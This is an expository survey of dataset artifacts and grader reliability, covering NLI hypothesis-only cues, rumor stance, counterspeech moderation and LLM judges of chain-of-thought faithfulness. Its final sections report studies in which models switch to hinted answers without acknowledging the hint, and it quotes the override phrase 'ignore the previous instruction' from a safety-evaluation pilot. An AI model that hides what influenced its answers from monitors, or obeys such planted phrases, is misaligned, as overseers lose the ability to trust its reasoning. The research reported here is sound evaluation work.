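The best-known example is the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), a set of about 570,000 sentence pairs published in 2015. Crowd workers read the caption of a photograph and wrote three new sentences: one definitely true given the caption, one that might be true and one definitely not true. The caption became the premise, and the three sentences became hypotheses labeled entailment, neutral and contradiction.

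Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, showed that the workers had writing habits that give clues to the label. For a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men, the entailed sentence says there are "at least three people", the neutral one adds that she is providing for her family, and the contradiction says that she is not taking money. Across the corpus, entailed sentences tend to use general words such as "animal" and "outdoors". Neutral ones tend to be longer and to add purposes and descriptive details. Contradictions tend to contain negations. They also mention sleeping, which is incompatible with almost any activity in a caption, and cats, probably because many of the photographs show dogs. The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits, since their worked example used the words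 "animals" and "outdoors" for entailment and put the pets on a couch for contradiction.

A simple text classifier labeled 67 percent of SNLI correctly when given only the hypotheses, compared with 34 percent for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a later corpus that draws its premises from fiction, letters, phone calls and other genres, it scored 52 to 54 percent. Even the words that best predicted a label were rare, so the classifier must have combined many weak cues.

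Poliak and colleagues ran a hypothesis-only model on ten datasets, and on six of them it beat always guessing the most common label. The table gives accuracy in percent for six of the ten datasets, along with the best result at the time from a model that used both texts. The first two figures in the MultiNLI row are from development data.

| Dataset | How its creators made the pairs | Most common label | Hypothesis only | Best with both texts |
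|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | People wrote the hypotheses | 34.3 | 69.0 | 89.3 |
| MultiNLI | People wrote the hypotheses | 35.5 | 55.5 | 80.6 |
| SPR | Automatic conversion | 65.4 | 86.6 | 80.6 |
| SciTail | People judged existing pairs | 60.0 | 66.6 | 77.3 |
| SICK | People judged existing pairs | 56.9 | 56.9 | 84.6 |
| DPR | Automatic conversion | 50.0 | 50.0 | 49.5 |

On SPR, which asks about the roles of participants in an event, the hypothesis-only model did better than any published model that used both texts. On SICK it did no better than always giving the most common label, while models that used both texts reached 84.6 percent. This is evidence that good NLI scores don't come only from one-text cues. However, Gururangan and colleagues cite earlier work in which wording shared between the texts strongly predicted SICK's labels, so those models may not have reasoned about entailment.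 In DPR, each hypothesis replaces a pronoun with a correct or incorrect referent, so a wrong one may claim that people raise dogs because dogs are afraid of thieves. A person could often reject such a sentence without seeing the premise, but the hypothesis-only model of 2018 performed at chance.

Later models show the same pattern on SNLI. In *Dissecting vocabulary biases datasets through statistical testing and automated data augmentation*, Nguyen (2023) tested ELECTRA-small, a small pretrained model. It reached 88.3 percent accuracy when trained on both texts and 69.4 percent when trained on the hypotheses alone, so about two thirds of the improvement over guessing did not require the premise. Nguyen tried to weaken the cues by randomly replacing words or characters in the hypotheses, but the most effective method lowered hypothesis-only accuracy by only 1.1 points.

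### Whether graders with both texts ignore one

A strong hypothesis-only result shows that a grader could do well without the premise, but not that a grader trained on both texts ignores it. To test this, Gururangan and colleagues divided the test items into easy ones, which their hypothesis-only classifier had labeled correctly, and hard ones, which it had mislabeled. The best of three NLI models scored 93.4 percent on the easy SNLI items and 72.7 percent on the hard ones. On MultiNLI, the scores were 87.6 and 64.1 percent.

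Gururangan and colleagues concluded that the models relied heavily on the cues. The drop supports this, but the hard scores suggest that the models had learned more than the cues. The hard items are by definition the ones the hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong, so a model that copied that classifier would score zero on them. These models labeled roughly two thirds of them correctly, so they must have used the premise a good deal.

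Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this more directly. They chose items that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model had labeled correctly, kept the hypothesis and rewrote the premise by hand so that the correct label changed. A model that had learned only the cues would keep its old answer. In one item, the hypothesis is that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. The original premise, in which she walks the ox through a green field, contradicts this. The new premise, in which the ox carries her across the Sahara, entails it.

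A RoBERTa model trained on both texts mostly changed its answer. On the 300 edited SNLI pairs, its accuracy was between 76 and 90 percent for five of the six kinds of label change, but only 42 percent when the label went from neutral to entailment. Its average accuracy was 73 percent, compared with 91 percent on the ordinary test set. Some of the difference may be due to the new labels, on which two annotators had a kappa of 0.78. The result supports the title's claim that NLI models don't ignore context, though cues in the hypothesis may still sometimes override the premise.

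The size of that effect seems to depend on the training data. In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) replaced each premise with one from an unrelated pair, which should make the correct label neutral. They then counted how often a model that had answered "entailment" or "contradiction" changed its answer. Models trained on RTE, an older and smaller NLI dataset, did so 97 to 100 percent of the time. For models trained on MultiNLI, where one-text cues were much stronger, the range was 47 to 82 percent, so a model could keep its answer in up to about half of the cases even though the premise no longer supported it. But strong cues don't always make models ignore the rest of the input. In reading comprehension, a model given only part of the input could score very well, and models given the full input still changed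 their answers more than 95 percent of the time.

The same study found that a version of GPT-3 relied less on the premise when its prompt included labeled examples. With only an instruction, the model changed its answer on 92.9 percent of the altered MultiNLI pairs. With nine examples, the share fell to 62.0 percent, even though accuracy on the ordinary test rose. Elazar and colleagues suspect that GPT-3 had memorized parts of the dataset. The examples may instead have taught it the dataset's cues, which would explain why it changed its answer more often without them. Either way, someone who checked only accuracy would have chosen the prompt with examples, even though the model relied less on the premise with that prompt.

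Adding mismatched pairs labeled "neutral" to the training data nearly solved the problem for the fine-tuned model T5-large. Its share of changed answers rose from 71.5 to 99.7 percent, with no loss of accuracy. For GPT-3, adding such pairs to the prompt raised the share from 66.2 to 76.7 percent but cut accuracy by 11 points. However, a grader can pass this test by checking how many words the two texts share, since a random premise usually shares few with the hypothesis. The near-perfect score shows that T5-large learned to notice an unrelated premise, which is easier than judging a related one.

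More recent tests have mostly used older models. *Don't Learn, Ground* (2025) gave graders uninformative premises and compared their accuracy on easy and hard hypotheses. RoBERTa, a 2019 model, had a gap of 23.3 points and fell below chance on the hard ones. Systems that turned the premise into an image and checked the hypothesis against it stayed close to chance on the hard ones, as a grader without useful information should. Few studies have measured how often the LLMs of 2026 neglect a premise. A prompted judge hasn't been specially trained on a dataset's cues, which should help, but it could still learn them from a copy of the dataset in its pretraining data or from the labeled examples developers often add to its prompt.

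### Cues in data written by language models

Developers now often have LLMs write training pairs, which is cheaper than paying crowd workers. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, tested whether this avoids the old habits by giving three LLMs the instructions that SNLI's crowd workers had received. It made the cues stronger. An earlier version of the study, Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, lists the accuracy of a hypothesis-only classifier on each set:

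| Who wrote the hypotheses | Hypothesis-only accuracy |
|---|---|
| Crowd workers (SNLI) | 72% |
| Mistral 7B | 86% |
| Llama 2 70B | 91% |
| GPT-4 | 96% |

The researchers checked 300 of GPT-4's pairs by hand and agreed with 94 percent of the labels, slightly more than for SNLI. But GPT-4's contradictions were repetitive. The phrase "swimming in a pool" appears in over 10,000 of them, more than one in five. A simple classifier using only ten words could correctly label over 60 percent of each LLM's data, whereas on SNLI it barely did better than always guessing the most common label. Some of the words that gave away the label came from the example in the prompt.

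A classifier trained on the crowd workers' hypotheses alone scored 88 percent on GPT-4's pairs, compared with 72 percent on SNLI. GPT-4's hypotheses therefore seem to share many of the crowd workers' patterns and to follow them more consistently. The LLMs in the study are several generations old, and newer models may write more varied contradictions. The researchers also chose not to apply the filtering that most such datasets go through. A grader trained on unfiltered pairs like these would gain almost nothing by learning to use the premise.

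### Training against the cues

If the data can't be rewritten, developers can give less weight in training to the items that one text gives away. Mathew (2026), in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, tried this on SNLI. In a product of experts, training multiplies the probabilities from a hypothesis-only model with those from the main model, so that the main model has to learn only what the hypothesis doesn't already explain. Mathew's version is simpler. It trains the hypothesis-only model first and then gives each pair the weight

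w = 1 / (c^1.5 + ε)

when training the main model. Here c is the hypothesis-only model's confidence in its preferred label, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

The effect was small. The main model's predictions matched those of the hypothesis-only model on 45.0 percent of the test items, down from 49.9 percent with ordinary training, and accuracy fell from 89.3 to 89.1 percent. On 150 pairs with negation and a lot of shared wording, accuracy rose from 78.9 to 82.7 percent, or about six more correct pairs.

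Even the drop in matching predictions is hard to interpret, because a perfect grader would also match the hypothesis-only model whenever that model is right. Mathew gives that model's accuracy as 45.8 percent in one place and 57.7 percent in another. If 45.8 is right, a perfect grader would match the hypothesis-only model on 45.8 percent of items, and the ordinary model started only four points above that. The 57.7 figure can't come from the same model and test, because two graders that are right on 57.7 and 89.1 percent of the items must agree on at least 46.8 percent. Both figures are well below the 69.4 percent that Nguyen got from the same architecture, so Mathew's hypothesis-only model probably missed many of the cues.

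Another weakness of the formula is that it lowers the weight of every pair on which the hypothesis-only model is confident, even when that model is wrong. For example, a pair whose hypothesis contains "nobody" and follows from its premise is one of the best for teaching a grader to read the premise, but the formula gives it less weight.

### Replies to rumors

Stance towards a message is a harder test than NLI because people wrote the replies for their own purposes rather than to instructions. Li and Scarton (2023), in *Can We Identify Stance Without Target Arguments?*, studied Twitter threads that begin with a rumor, such as a claim about a shooting or a plane crash. The grader decides whether each reply supports the rumor, denies it, asks about it or just comments.

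Li and Scarton first worked out which replies need the original tweet. Two annotators saw only the reply, said whether they would need the original to infer the stance, and guessed the stance. If the guess was wrong, the researchers counted the reply as target-dependent whatever the annotator had said. The annotators agreed on 72.5 percent of the replies (kappa 0.565), so the distinction is somewhat unclear. In the test set, 72 percent of denials showed their stance without the original tweet, many of them blunt statements such as "Fake news" or "This is false". Only 30 percent of queries and 13 percent of supporting replies did. None of the 50 sampled comments did, since a reader has to know the rumor to tell that a reply has no bearing on it.

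They then compared graders with and without the original tweet. The scores are weighted F2, a variant of F1 that counts recall more heavily than precision and here gives most weight to support and denial. BERTweet is a classifier pretrained on tweets. The LLaMA model is an early open LLM with 30 billion parameters, which the researchers prompted without further training.

| Grader | All replies | Target-dependent | Not target-dependent |
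|---|---|---|---|
| BERTweet, reply only | 0.477 | 0.346 | 0.749 |
| BERTweet, both tweets | 0.435 | 0.329 | 0.635 |
| LLaMA, reply only | 0.256 | 0.227 | 0.319 |
| LLaMA, both tweets | 0.419 | 0.318 | 0.685 |
| Li and Scarton's repair | 0.510 | 0.396 | 0.802 |

The BERTweet model that never saw the original tweet did better overall than the one that did. Its score fell from 0.749 to 0.346 on the target-dependent replies, which is unsurprising for a grader without the target. But the model with both tweets fell almost as far, to 0.329. It did slightly better on target-dependent support and slightly worse on target-dependent denial. Four older systems that used the whole conversation did worse still, with overall scores between 0.150 and 0.371.

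Part of the drop comes from denials making up most of the replies that can stand alone but only a small minority of those that can't, and from the annotation rule, which guarantees that people found the stand-alone replies easy. But the drop is just as clear among denials alone, where the reply-only model scored 0.894 when the reply could stand alone and 0.206 when it couldn't.

To test how the model given both tweets used the original, Li and Scarton blanked out the original or replaced it with a tweet about another rumor. On target-dependent denials, 70 percent of the model's predictions stayed the same with a blank and 83 percent with the wrong rumor. The figures were above 93 percent for queries but only 40 to 54 percent for supporting replies. Predictions changed about as often on supporting replies that could stand alone, so these changes are not good evidence that the model was comparing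 the tweets. The original tweet did affect the model, but apparently did not help it most on the replies that depended on it.

The repair has three parts. The grader encodes the two tweets separately and then uses cross-attention, which lets each word of the reply draw on the words of the original. Training weights each item by one minus the probability that the reply-only model gives to the true label, so items with misleading cues count most. This weighting avoids the weakness in Mathew's formula. The system then combines the new grader's output with the reply-only model's. The overall score rose to 0.510. It was 0.458 without the weighting and 0.438 without the cross-attention, both lower than the plain reply-only model's score.

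The repaired system scored about 0.05 higher than the reply-only model on both groups of replies, so the gap between the two groups stayed at about 0.40. Nearly all the gain on target-dependent replies came from those that supported the rumor. On target-dependent denials, the repaired system scored 0.211, compared with 0.206 for the reply-only model, which never saw the rumor.

Garg and Caragea (2024) noted in *Stanceformer* that stance models perform about the same with and without the target, and they tried a different fix. They added a constant to the attention scores between words in the target, which improved their strongest BERT-based models by about one to two points on three datasets. This change makes the target's words attend more to one another but doesn't directly make the text's words attend to the target, which may be why it helped so little.

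### Sentiment and favored targets in LLMs

BERTweet and the LLaMA model are far behind current graders, and their results suggest a difference between LLMs and fine-tuned classifiers. LLaMA did much better when given the original tweet, while BERTweet did worse. But LLMs can also rely too heavily on one text. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Biases of Large Language Models in Stance Detection*, found that GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 tended to label texts with a positive tone "for" and texts with a negative tone "against", whatever the target. A model with this tendency would probably mislabel the alarmed tweet that favors taking climate change seriously.

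To measure the habit, they sorted texts by sentiment and calculated how much recall varied between stance labels within each group. A score of zero would mean that the grader recognized every stance equally well within each group. GPT-3.5 scored 23.7 on a dataset of tweets about American politicians with two stance labels. With two labels, the score is half the difference in recall, so within a typical sentiment group the model was about 47 points better at finding one stance than the other. Its macro-F1 on the same data was 81.6, which does not show this difference. Some of the difference may reflect real difficulty, because supportive tweets with a negative tone could be harder for people too, and the study has no human comparison.

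Telling the models that sentiment was a misleading cue had little effect. GPT-3.5's bias score went from 23.7 to 23.5 on the politicians dataset, fell from 27.1 to 23.8 on a second dataset and rose from 28.7 to 30.5 on a third. Four worked examples with reasoning cut its score from 27.1 to 18.1 on the second dataset and from 28.7 to 16.3 on the third, and raised macro-F1 by 15 and 20 points, but the same kind of prompt made Llama 2's bias worse on both. These results are more mixed than Li and colleagues' conclusion that prompting doesn't fix the problem.

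A grader can also guess the label from A alone. Li and colleagues found that the models leaned towards particular stances on particular people and topics, which they call target preference bias. A grader with this bias can still score well on some datasets. In one of their datasets, 335 tweets agree that climate change is a real concern and 26 disagree, so a grader that always answered "for" on this target would be right about 93 percent of the tweets that take a side. Again, telling GPT-3.5 to judge only the text made little difference.

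Both models are now obsolete, and it isn't clear how much newer LLMs share these biases. GPT-5.2's high accuracy on arguments from debate portals suggests that a strong model makes few such mistakes on clearly argued text, but confirming that it used the theses would require a second run without them.

### When a cue is good evidence

Reading only one text is a poor way to judge how two texts relate, but that doesn't mean graders should ignore what one text suggests. "This is false" usually signals denial, and a person who overheard it would conclude the same. Gururangan and colleagues make a similar point about NLI, that the cues don't make any single example incorrect. For example, a dog is an animal, and a hypothesis that uses the more general word often follows from the premise.

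Bayes' rule shows how a grader should combine the cue with the other text. For two labels, 1 and 0,

P(Y=1 | A, B) / P(Y=0 | A, B) = [P(Y=1 | B) / P(Y=0 | B)] × [P(A | Y=1, B) / P(A | Y=0, B)].

The first factor on the right is the estimate from B alone, and the second is how much A should change it. Suppose nine in ten replies reading "Fake news" disagree with the post above them, so the first factor is nine to one for disagreement. If the post says sharks are swimming in the subway, it gives no reason to change that estimate. If the post says the shark story is a hoax, the reply almost certainly agrees with it, and the second factor should outweigh the first. A grader that uses only the first factor would predict disagreement in both cases, which is reasonable for the first post but wrong for the second.

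The first factor can also be wrong in itself, because it comes from the grader's training data. In the SNLI data that Proebsting and Poliak examined, 84 percent of the hypotheses containing "sleeping" were contradictions. This pattern reflects how people contradict captions of active scenes, and it would be useless for judging claims about patients in a sleep clinic. Similarly, Poliak and colleagues consider world knowledge a defensible basis for a label, even if using it goes against the spirit of NLI, but they don't consider a dataset's statistical quirks defensible.

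Deleting the items with cues is also a poor solution, because it removes true regularities along with the quirks and can create new cues. Gururangan and colleagues point out that if developers remove every contradiction containing "no", the word will indicate that a pair is neutral or entailed. They suggest balancing the cues across labels instead, so that "no" is equally common in all three.

The harm a one-text grader does also depends on what people use the labels for. A grader that only checks for phrases such as "fake" may be good enough to track whether denials of rumors are becoming more common. But if a platform wants to compare replies to rumors with replies to official corrections, a reply containing "fake" rejects the rumor in the first group and often sides with the correction in the second. The grader's labels would then show widespread opposition to the corrections, and collecting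 more replies wouldn't reduce the error.

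## Mentioning a claim, endorsing it and relying on it

A grader that reads both texts can still misjudge how they relate if it treats shared wording as agreement. A message about Main Street may contain the claim that closures ruin shops, endorse it or base its conclusion on it, and each of these gets a different label. All of the messages below contain the claim word for word.

| Message | Contains it | Endorses it | Conclusion depends on it |
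|---|---|---|---|
| "The traders say closures ruin shops. I'd close the street anyway, because children walk to school there." | Yes | No | No |
| "Closures ruin shops, sadly. But the gas main is leaking, so the street has to close." | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Closures ruin shops, so the street should stay open." | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A search for the words "closures ruin shops" gives the same result for every message, so word matching can show only whether a text mentions the claim, and it misses paraphrases such as "trade dies when the cars go". Whether a text endorses the claim depends on whose claim it is. Whether it relies on the claim depends on whether its conclusion would still have support without it. The leaking gas main is reason enough to close the street, whatever happens to the shops, so that conclusion doesn't rely on the claim.

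### Counterspeech that repeats what it rejects

Philosophers distinguish using words from mentioning them. "Bananas have a peel" uses the word "bananas" to talk about fruit, while "'Bananas' has seven letters" mentions it to talk about the word. People who quote a claim to reject it are also mentioning it. This matters for content moderation because counterspeech, which challenges hateful or false posts, often repeats their wording. The correct label then depends on whether the writer endorses the repeated words.

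In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested graders on existing pairs of a harmful statement and a reply that counters it. In one pair, the statement calls the mRNA vaccine an experimental gene therapy, and the reply says this description is inaccurate. Experts wrote the replies to hate speech, while social media users and recruited participants wrote the replies to misinformation. The longest run of words shared by a statement and its reply averaged 3.4 words.

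The graders judged one text at a time, for hate speech in half of the test and for misinformation in the other half. A perfect grader would flag every harmful statement and no counterspeech.

| Task | Grader | Harmful statements flagged | Counterspeech flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | ToxiGen HateBERT | 22% | 24% |
| Hate speech | Perspective (toxicity) | 63% | 20% |
| Hate speech | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 78% | 11% |
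| Hate speech | GPT-4 | 80% | 9% |
| Misinformation | RoBERTa fake-news classifier | 95% | 98% |
| Misinformation | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 86% | 22% |
| Misinformation | GPT-4 | 92% | 10% |

ToxiGen HateBERT and the fake-news classifier flagged counterspeech slightly more often than the statements it countered, so they could not tell the two apart. GPT-4 was much better but still flagged about one reply in ten. These models are all several generations old, so the rates are weak evidence about current LLMs.

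The errors were more common with some topics and words. GPT-4 flagged 12 percent of the replies to hate against Jewish people but less than 1 percent of the replies to hate against migrants. In the misinformation test, replies containing "vaccine" or "mRNA" were more likely to be flagged, while replies with words of open rejection, such as "fake" and "lying", were more likely to be labeled correctly. GPT-4 also flagged 25 percent of the misinformation replies that contained quotation marks and 10 percent of those that didn't, though the test statistics imply that only about 20 replies contained them. Gligorić and colleagues suspect that people quote word for word when the language is especially harsh.

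The researchers also asked GPT-4 whether each text used or mentioned harmful language. It mistook 20 percent of the replies to hate speech and 23 percent of the replies to misinformation for uses, about twice the rates at which it flagged them. It flagged 15.8 percent of the counterspeech it had misread as use and 4.5 percent of the rest. Gligorić and colleagues conclude that confusing mention with use leads to moderation errors. The two are clearly linked, but GPT-4 did not flag 84 percent of the misread replies, so the confusion often didn't lead to a moderation error. Badly worded replies that are hard to judge on either question may also explain some of the link.

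GPT-4 flagged less counterspeech when the prompt taught it the distinction. The full prompt explained use and mention, stated that mentioning harmful language doesn't make a text harmful, gave examples, and told GPT-4 to reason step by step before choosing a label. It reduced the share of counterspeech flagged from 8.9 to 1.6 percent for hate speech and from 10.2 to 4.2 percent for misinformation. Examples alone or the instruction alone produced part of this reduction. The researchers didn't test step-by-step reasoning without the explanation, so some of the improvement may have come from reasoning step by step.

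The prompt also reduced the share of hate speech GPT-4 caught, from 80.0 to 77.6 percent. It prevented about seven in every hundred counterspeech replies from being wrongly flagged as hateful, but let through about two more in every hundred hateful statements. On a platform with more than three hateful statements for every counterspeech reply, the prompt would therefore add more errors than it removes. It could still be worthwhile if deleting a reply does more harm than missing a hateful post.

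Some of the reference labels are doubtful. One text labeled as using misinformation reports that a South African judge called the COVID vaccine satanic, then describes such ideas as delusions. This looks like a mention, but a grader that didn't flag it would be marked wrong. The study also has no human scores for comparison.

A later test found much higher error rates in small models. Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025), in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, ran three open LLMs on HateCheck, a set of sentences designed to expose specific weaknesses in hate speech classifiers. The models did worst on counterspeech such as "If you say 'I hate gay people,' then you are a bigot!" Llama 3 8B, the best of the three overall, mislabeled 94 percent of the counterspeech sentences. It is far smaller than GPT-4 and tended to flag harmless texts in general, so this result doesn't mean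 that graders have become worse since GPT-4. HateCheck's sentences may also be harder, since they can quote a complete hateful statement.

More recent evidence is limited. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) reports that hate speech models still mislabel tweets that quote or mention hate. *Speaking of Language* (2026) lists as an open question how well language models distinguish mention from use.

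### Three graders for the same reasoning traces

A similar distinction applies to reasoning traces, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. Researchers sometimes add a hint to a question and check whether the trace presents the hint as a reason for the answer. A trace can mention the hint without presenting it as a reason.

*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) compared three graders on this task. The traces came from 12 open-weight models answering 498 multiple-choice questions, with and without hints towards a wrong answer. Young counted a model as influenced if it switched to the hinted answer when the hint was present. Models switched in this way 10,276 times with text hints, and each grader labeled all of the resulting traces.

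The simplest grader looked for 38 patterns of words, such as a statement that a professor "suggested" something. The second, a pipeline, accepted every trace that matched a pattern and passed the rest to a panel of three LLMs. The panel voted on whether the hint was "load-bearing", meaning that the trace depended on it to reach the answer. The last grader, Claude Sonnet 4, an LLM from 2025, answered the panel's question about every trace. Under the prompt, the answer should be "no" if a trace mentioned the hint but the reasoning that followed was independent of it.

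The pattern matcher accepted 74.4 percent of the traces, the pipeline 82.6 percent and Sonnet 69.7 percent. The pattern matcher's figure is uncertain because it fits Young's results by model but not the results by type of hint, which imply 81.9 percent. If the higher figure is right, the panel accepted hardly any of the traces it received, and the pattern matcher accounted for almost all of the pipeline's acceptances.

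The pipeline and Sonnet disagreed much more on some types of hint than on others. Each type points to an answer in a different way: a Stanford professor believes it (sycophancy), the model chose it in an earlier conversation (consistency), it appears in an answer-key tag (metadata), the automated grading system expects it (grader), or it comes from unauthorized access to the answer key (unethical).

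| Hint | Both yes | Only pipeline yes | Only Sonnet yes | Both no | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1,095 | 883 | 2 | 54 | 0.06 |
| Consistency | 179 | 267 | 52 | 152 | 0.11 |
| Metadata | 773 | 151 | 297 | 310 | 0.36 |
| Grader | 1,968 | 313 | 230 | 318 | 0.42 |
| Unethical | 2,424 | 432 | 141 | 235 | 0.35 |

For sycophancy hints, the graders agreed on 1,095 + 54 of the 2,034 traces, so the observed agreement is

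p_o = 1,149 / 2,034 = 0.565.

The pipeline said yes to 1,978 traces (97.2 percent) and Sonnet to 1,097 (53.9 percent). At these rates, chance agreement is

p_e = 0.972 × 0.539 + 0.028 × 0.461 = 0.537.

Kappa is therefore

κ = (0.565 − 0.537) / (1 − 0.537) = 0.06.

This kappa is close to zero, but the two graders weren't labeling at random. The pipeline accepted all but two of the traces that Sonnet accepted, plus hundreds more. Kappa is low because the pipeline accepted almost everything. Given how often each grader accepted a trace, the highest possible kappa was about 0.064, so they agreed nearly as much as those rates allowed.

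For grader hints, each grader accepted about four in five traces. Observed agreement was 0.808 and expected agreement was 0.670, which gives a kappa of 0.42. Here the disagreements went both ways, with 313 traces that only the pipeline accepted and 230 that only Sonnet accepted. A stricter standard on one side can't produce disagreements in both directions, so although kappa is higher, there is more disagreement that is hard to explain by strictness.

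### Why the model rankings changed

Young also ranked the models by how often they acknowledged the hints that had influenced them. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B came first with the pipeline (98.9 percent) and seventh with Sonnet (68.3 percent). OLMo-3.1-32B, from the research institute AI2, was ninth with the pipeline (71.9 percent) and third with Sonnet (81.0 percent). The correlation between the two rankings was 0.67, but with only 12 models the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.16 to 0.90, so it is unclear how similar the rankings are.

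Results for each type of hint in the companion study, *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), suggest why Qwen fell. Sonnet accepted 96 percent of Qwen's traces for grader hints but only 24 percent for sycophancy hints, the lowest share of any model. The pipeline rejected only 1 percent of Qwen's traces overall, so it must have accepted nearly all the sycophancy traces that Sonnet rejected. Qwen apparently tended to mention the professor and then present the answer as its own work. In Young's example of this pattern, the model notes that the professor suggested B, analyzes the chemistry and says that it also arrives at B. The pattern matcher accepts that trace, but Sonnet rejects it.

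OLMo's rise needs another explanation, because Sonnet accepted more of its traces than the pipeline did. The patterns matched only about two thirds of OLMo's traces, and the panel then rejected many that Sonnet accepted when asked the same question. One possible reason is that the panel was shown at most 4,000 characters of a trace, while Sonnet was shown up to 8,000, taken from the beginning and the end. OLMo's median trace was 3,290 tokens long, probably more than 10,000 characters, so the panel may not have seen the passage in which the model relied on the hint.

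*Lie to Me* describes the relative rankings as stable across the two graders. They may be stable at the very top and bottom, but anyone choosing a model for its openness about hints would pick Qwen based on one grader's results and not the other's.

### Checking the judges against people

Young had no human labels, so the three rates can't show which grader was most accurate. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) labelled 100 traces from models that had switched to a hinted answer, then checked two LLM judges against those labels. The judges had to decide whether each trace contained an explicit statement that the hint had influenced the answer. Accuracy was 80 percent for gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, and 87 percent for GPT-4o. Precision, the share of a judge's yes labels that were correct, was 36 percent for gpt-oss-20b and 80 percent for GPT-4o.

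The published percentages imply these counts:

| | gpt-oss-20b | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Correct yes | 5 | 4 |
| Wrong yes | 9 | 1 |
| Wrong no | 11 | 12 |
| Correct no | 75 | 83 |

Only 16 of the 100 traces acknowledged the hint, so labeling every trace "no" would have been 84 percent accurate, better than gpt-oss-20b. With so few positives, even a low rate of false alarms greatly reduces precision. gpt-oss-20b wrongly labeled 11 percent of the 84 traces that didn't acknowledge the hint as "yes", producing nine false alarms and only five correct detections.

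In general, if a share π of the items is positive, precision equals

π × TPR / [π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR],

where TPR is the share of positives that the judge catches and FPR is the share of negatives that it wrongly accepts. For gpt-oss-20b, these are 0.31 and 0.11. With 16 percent positives, precision is 36 percent. If half of the traces had acknowledged the hint, the same judge would have reached a precision of about 74 percent without getting any better at reading, and its accuracy would have dropped to 60 percent.

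GPT-4o's advantage is also smaller than its precision suggests. It answered yes only five times, so one more false alarm would have lowered its precision from 80 to 67 percent. It found four of the 16 acknowledgments, one fewer than the small judge. The two judges' balanced accuracies are nearly equal, at 0.62 and 0.60. The human labels may also contain mistakes, and the study doesn't report how well two people would agree on them.

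Missing rare labels is also a problem when judges assess a model's safety. In *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (Reynolds, 2026), some items test whether a model treats words such as "ignore the previous instruction" as a command or as a quotation. An LLM judge graded 54 outputs after being shown the expected behavior. Its agreement with Reynolds's own labels ranged from 67 to 98 percent across label types, but it agreed on none of the outputs that Reynolds had marked as a safety risk or a partial success. In repeat runs with three judge models, none found more than two of the 11 partial successes. This was a small pilot, built on 18 prompts and one person's labels, but it shows that a judge can have a high agreement rate and still miss every case that a safety test is meant to find.

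### Different definitions or different mistakes

Young argues that the graders disagree because the pattern matcher measures whether a trace mentions the hint, while Sonnet measures whether the trace depends on it. If so, both can be right about the same trace, and their disagreement isn't evidence that either is bad at judging relations.

This explanation works well for sycophancy hints. A trace that relies on the professor's opinion will usually mention the professor, so the traces that depend on the hint should be a subset of those that mention it. The counts match this almost exactly, with 883 disagreements in one direction and two in the other.

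Definitions also vary between studies. The judge in *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) counts a trace as acknowledging the hint even if it mentions the suggestion only to reject it. Young's prompt tells the judge to answer no in that case. Young's results for the model DeepSeek-R1 were 94.8 percent with the pipeline and 74.8 percent with Sonnet, while Chen and colleagues had earlier reported 39 percent. Chen and colleagues also used different hints and possibly another version of the model, so the definition is one of several possible reasons for the difference.

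But definitions can't explain all of the disagreement in Young's data. The pipeline rejected a trace only if it matched no pattern and the panel, which had the same prompt as Sonnet, then voted no. Across the five hints, the pipeline rejected 1,791 traces, and Sonnet accepted 722 of them (40 percent). Some of these disagreements may have arisen because the panel saw less of the trace. The rest are disagreements between LLMs about how to apply one definition, and at least one side must be wrong wherever the definition has a clear answer.

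Some of Sonnet's extra acceptances look doubtful. One of Young's examples is a trace in which answer D is said to seem "most consistent with the expected format", and Sonnet classifies this as an implicit reference to the metadata hint. The phrase might refer to the hint, or it might just be vague. A word search can't find indirect references, but a judge that can find them may also report some that aren't there.

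Newer judges also disagree under a shared rubric. In *Remembered as Brief* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen3.8 Flash graded the same answers for missing information. They agreed 82 percent of the time on whether an answer contained a given item, with a kappa of 0.63. They agreed 81 percent of the time on whether the answer disclosed an omission, but kappa was only 0.25. Much of the drop in kappa reflects uneven labels, since these figures imply chance agreement of about 51 percent on the first question and 75 percent on the second. Still, the judges were much less reliable at identifying disclosures than the raw agreement suggests.

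The comparison with human labels is the best evidence that graders can be wrong about stated reliance as well as define it differently, because Zaman and Srivastava used the same standard as their judges. Both judges missed at least two thirds of the traces that the researchers labelled as acknowledging the hint. There were only 16 such traces, which is too few to estimate the error rate closely.

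Even a perfect reader of the trace would learn only the reasons stated in it. In Young's chemistry example, Sonnet may be right that the trace presents B as the model's independent conclusion. But the model switched to B after seeing the professor's opinion, so it may not have reached B independently. To find out whether a hint affects the answers, researchers have to compare runs with and without it.

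Suppose a model gives the hinted answer in 50 percent of runs with the hint and in 10 percent without it. If at most 10 percent of the runs with the hint would have reached that answer without its influence, the hint affected at least

(0.50 − 0.10) / 0.50 = 80 percent

of the hinted answers. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, use this calculation and point out that it can't identify which individual answers the hint affected. Young's labels have the same limitation, because a model that switches its answer once may have done so for some other reason.

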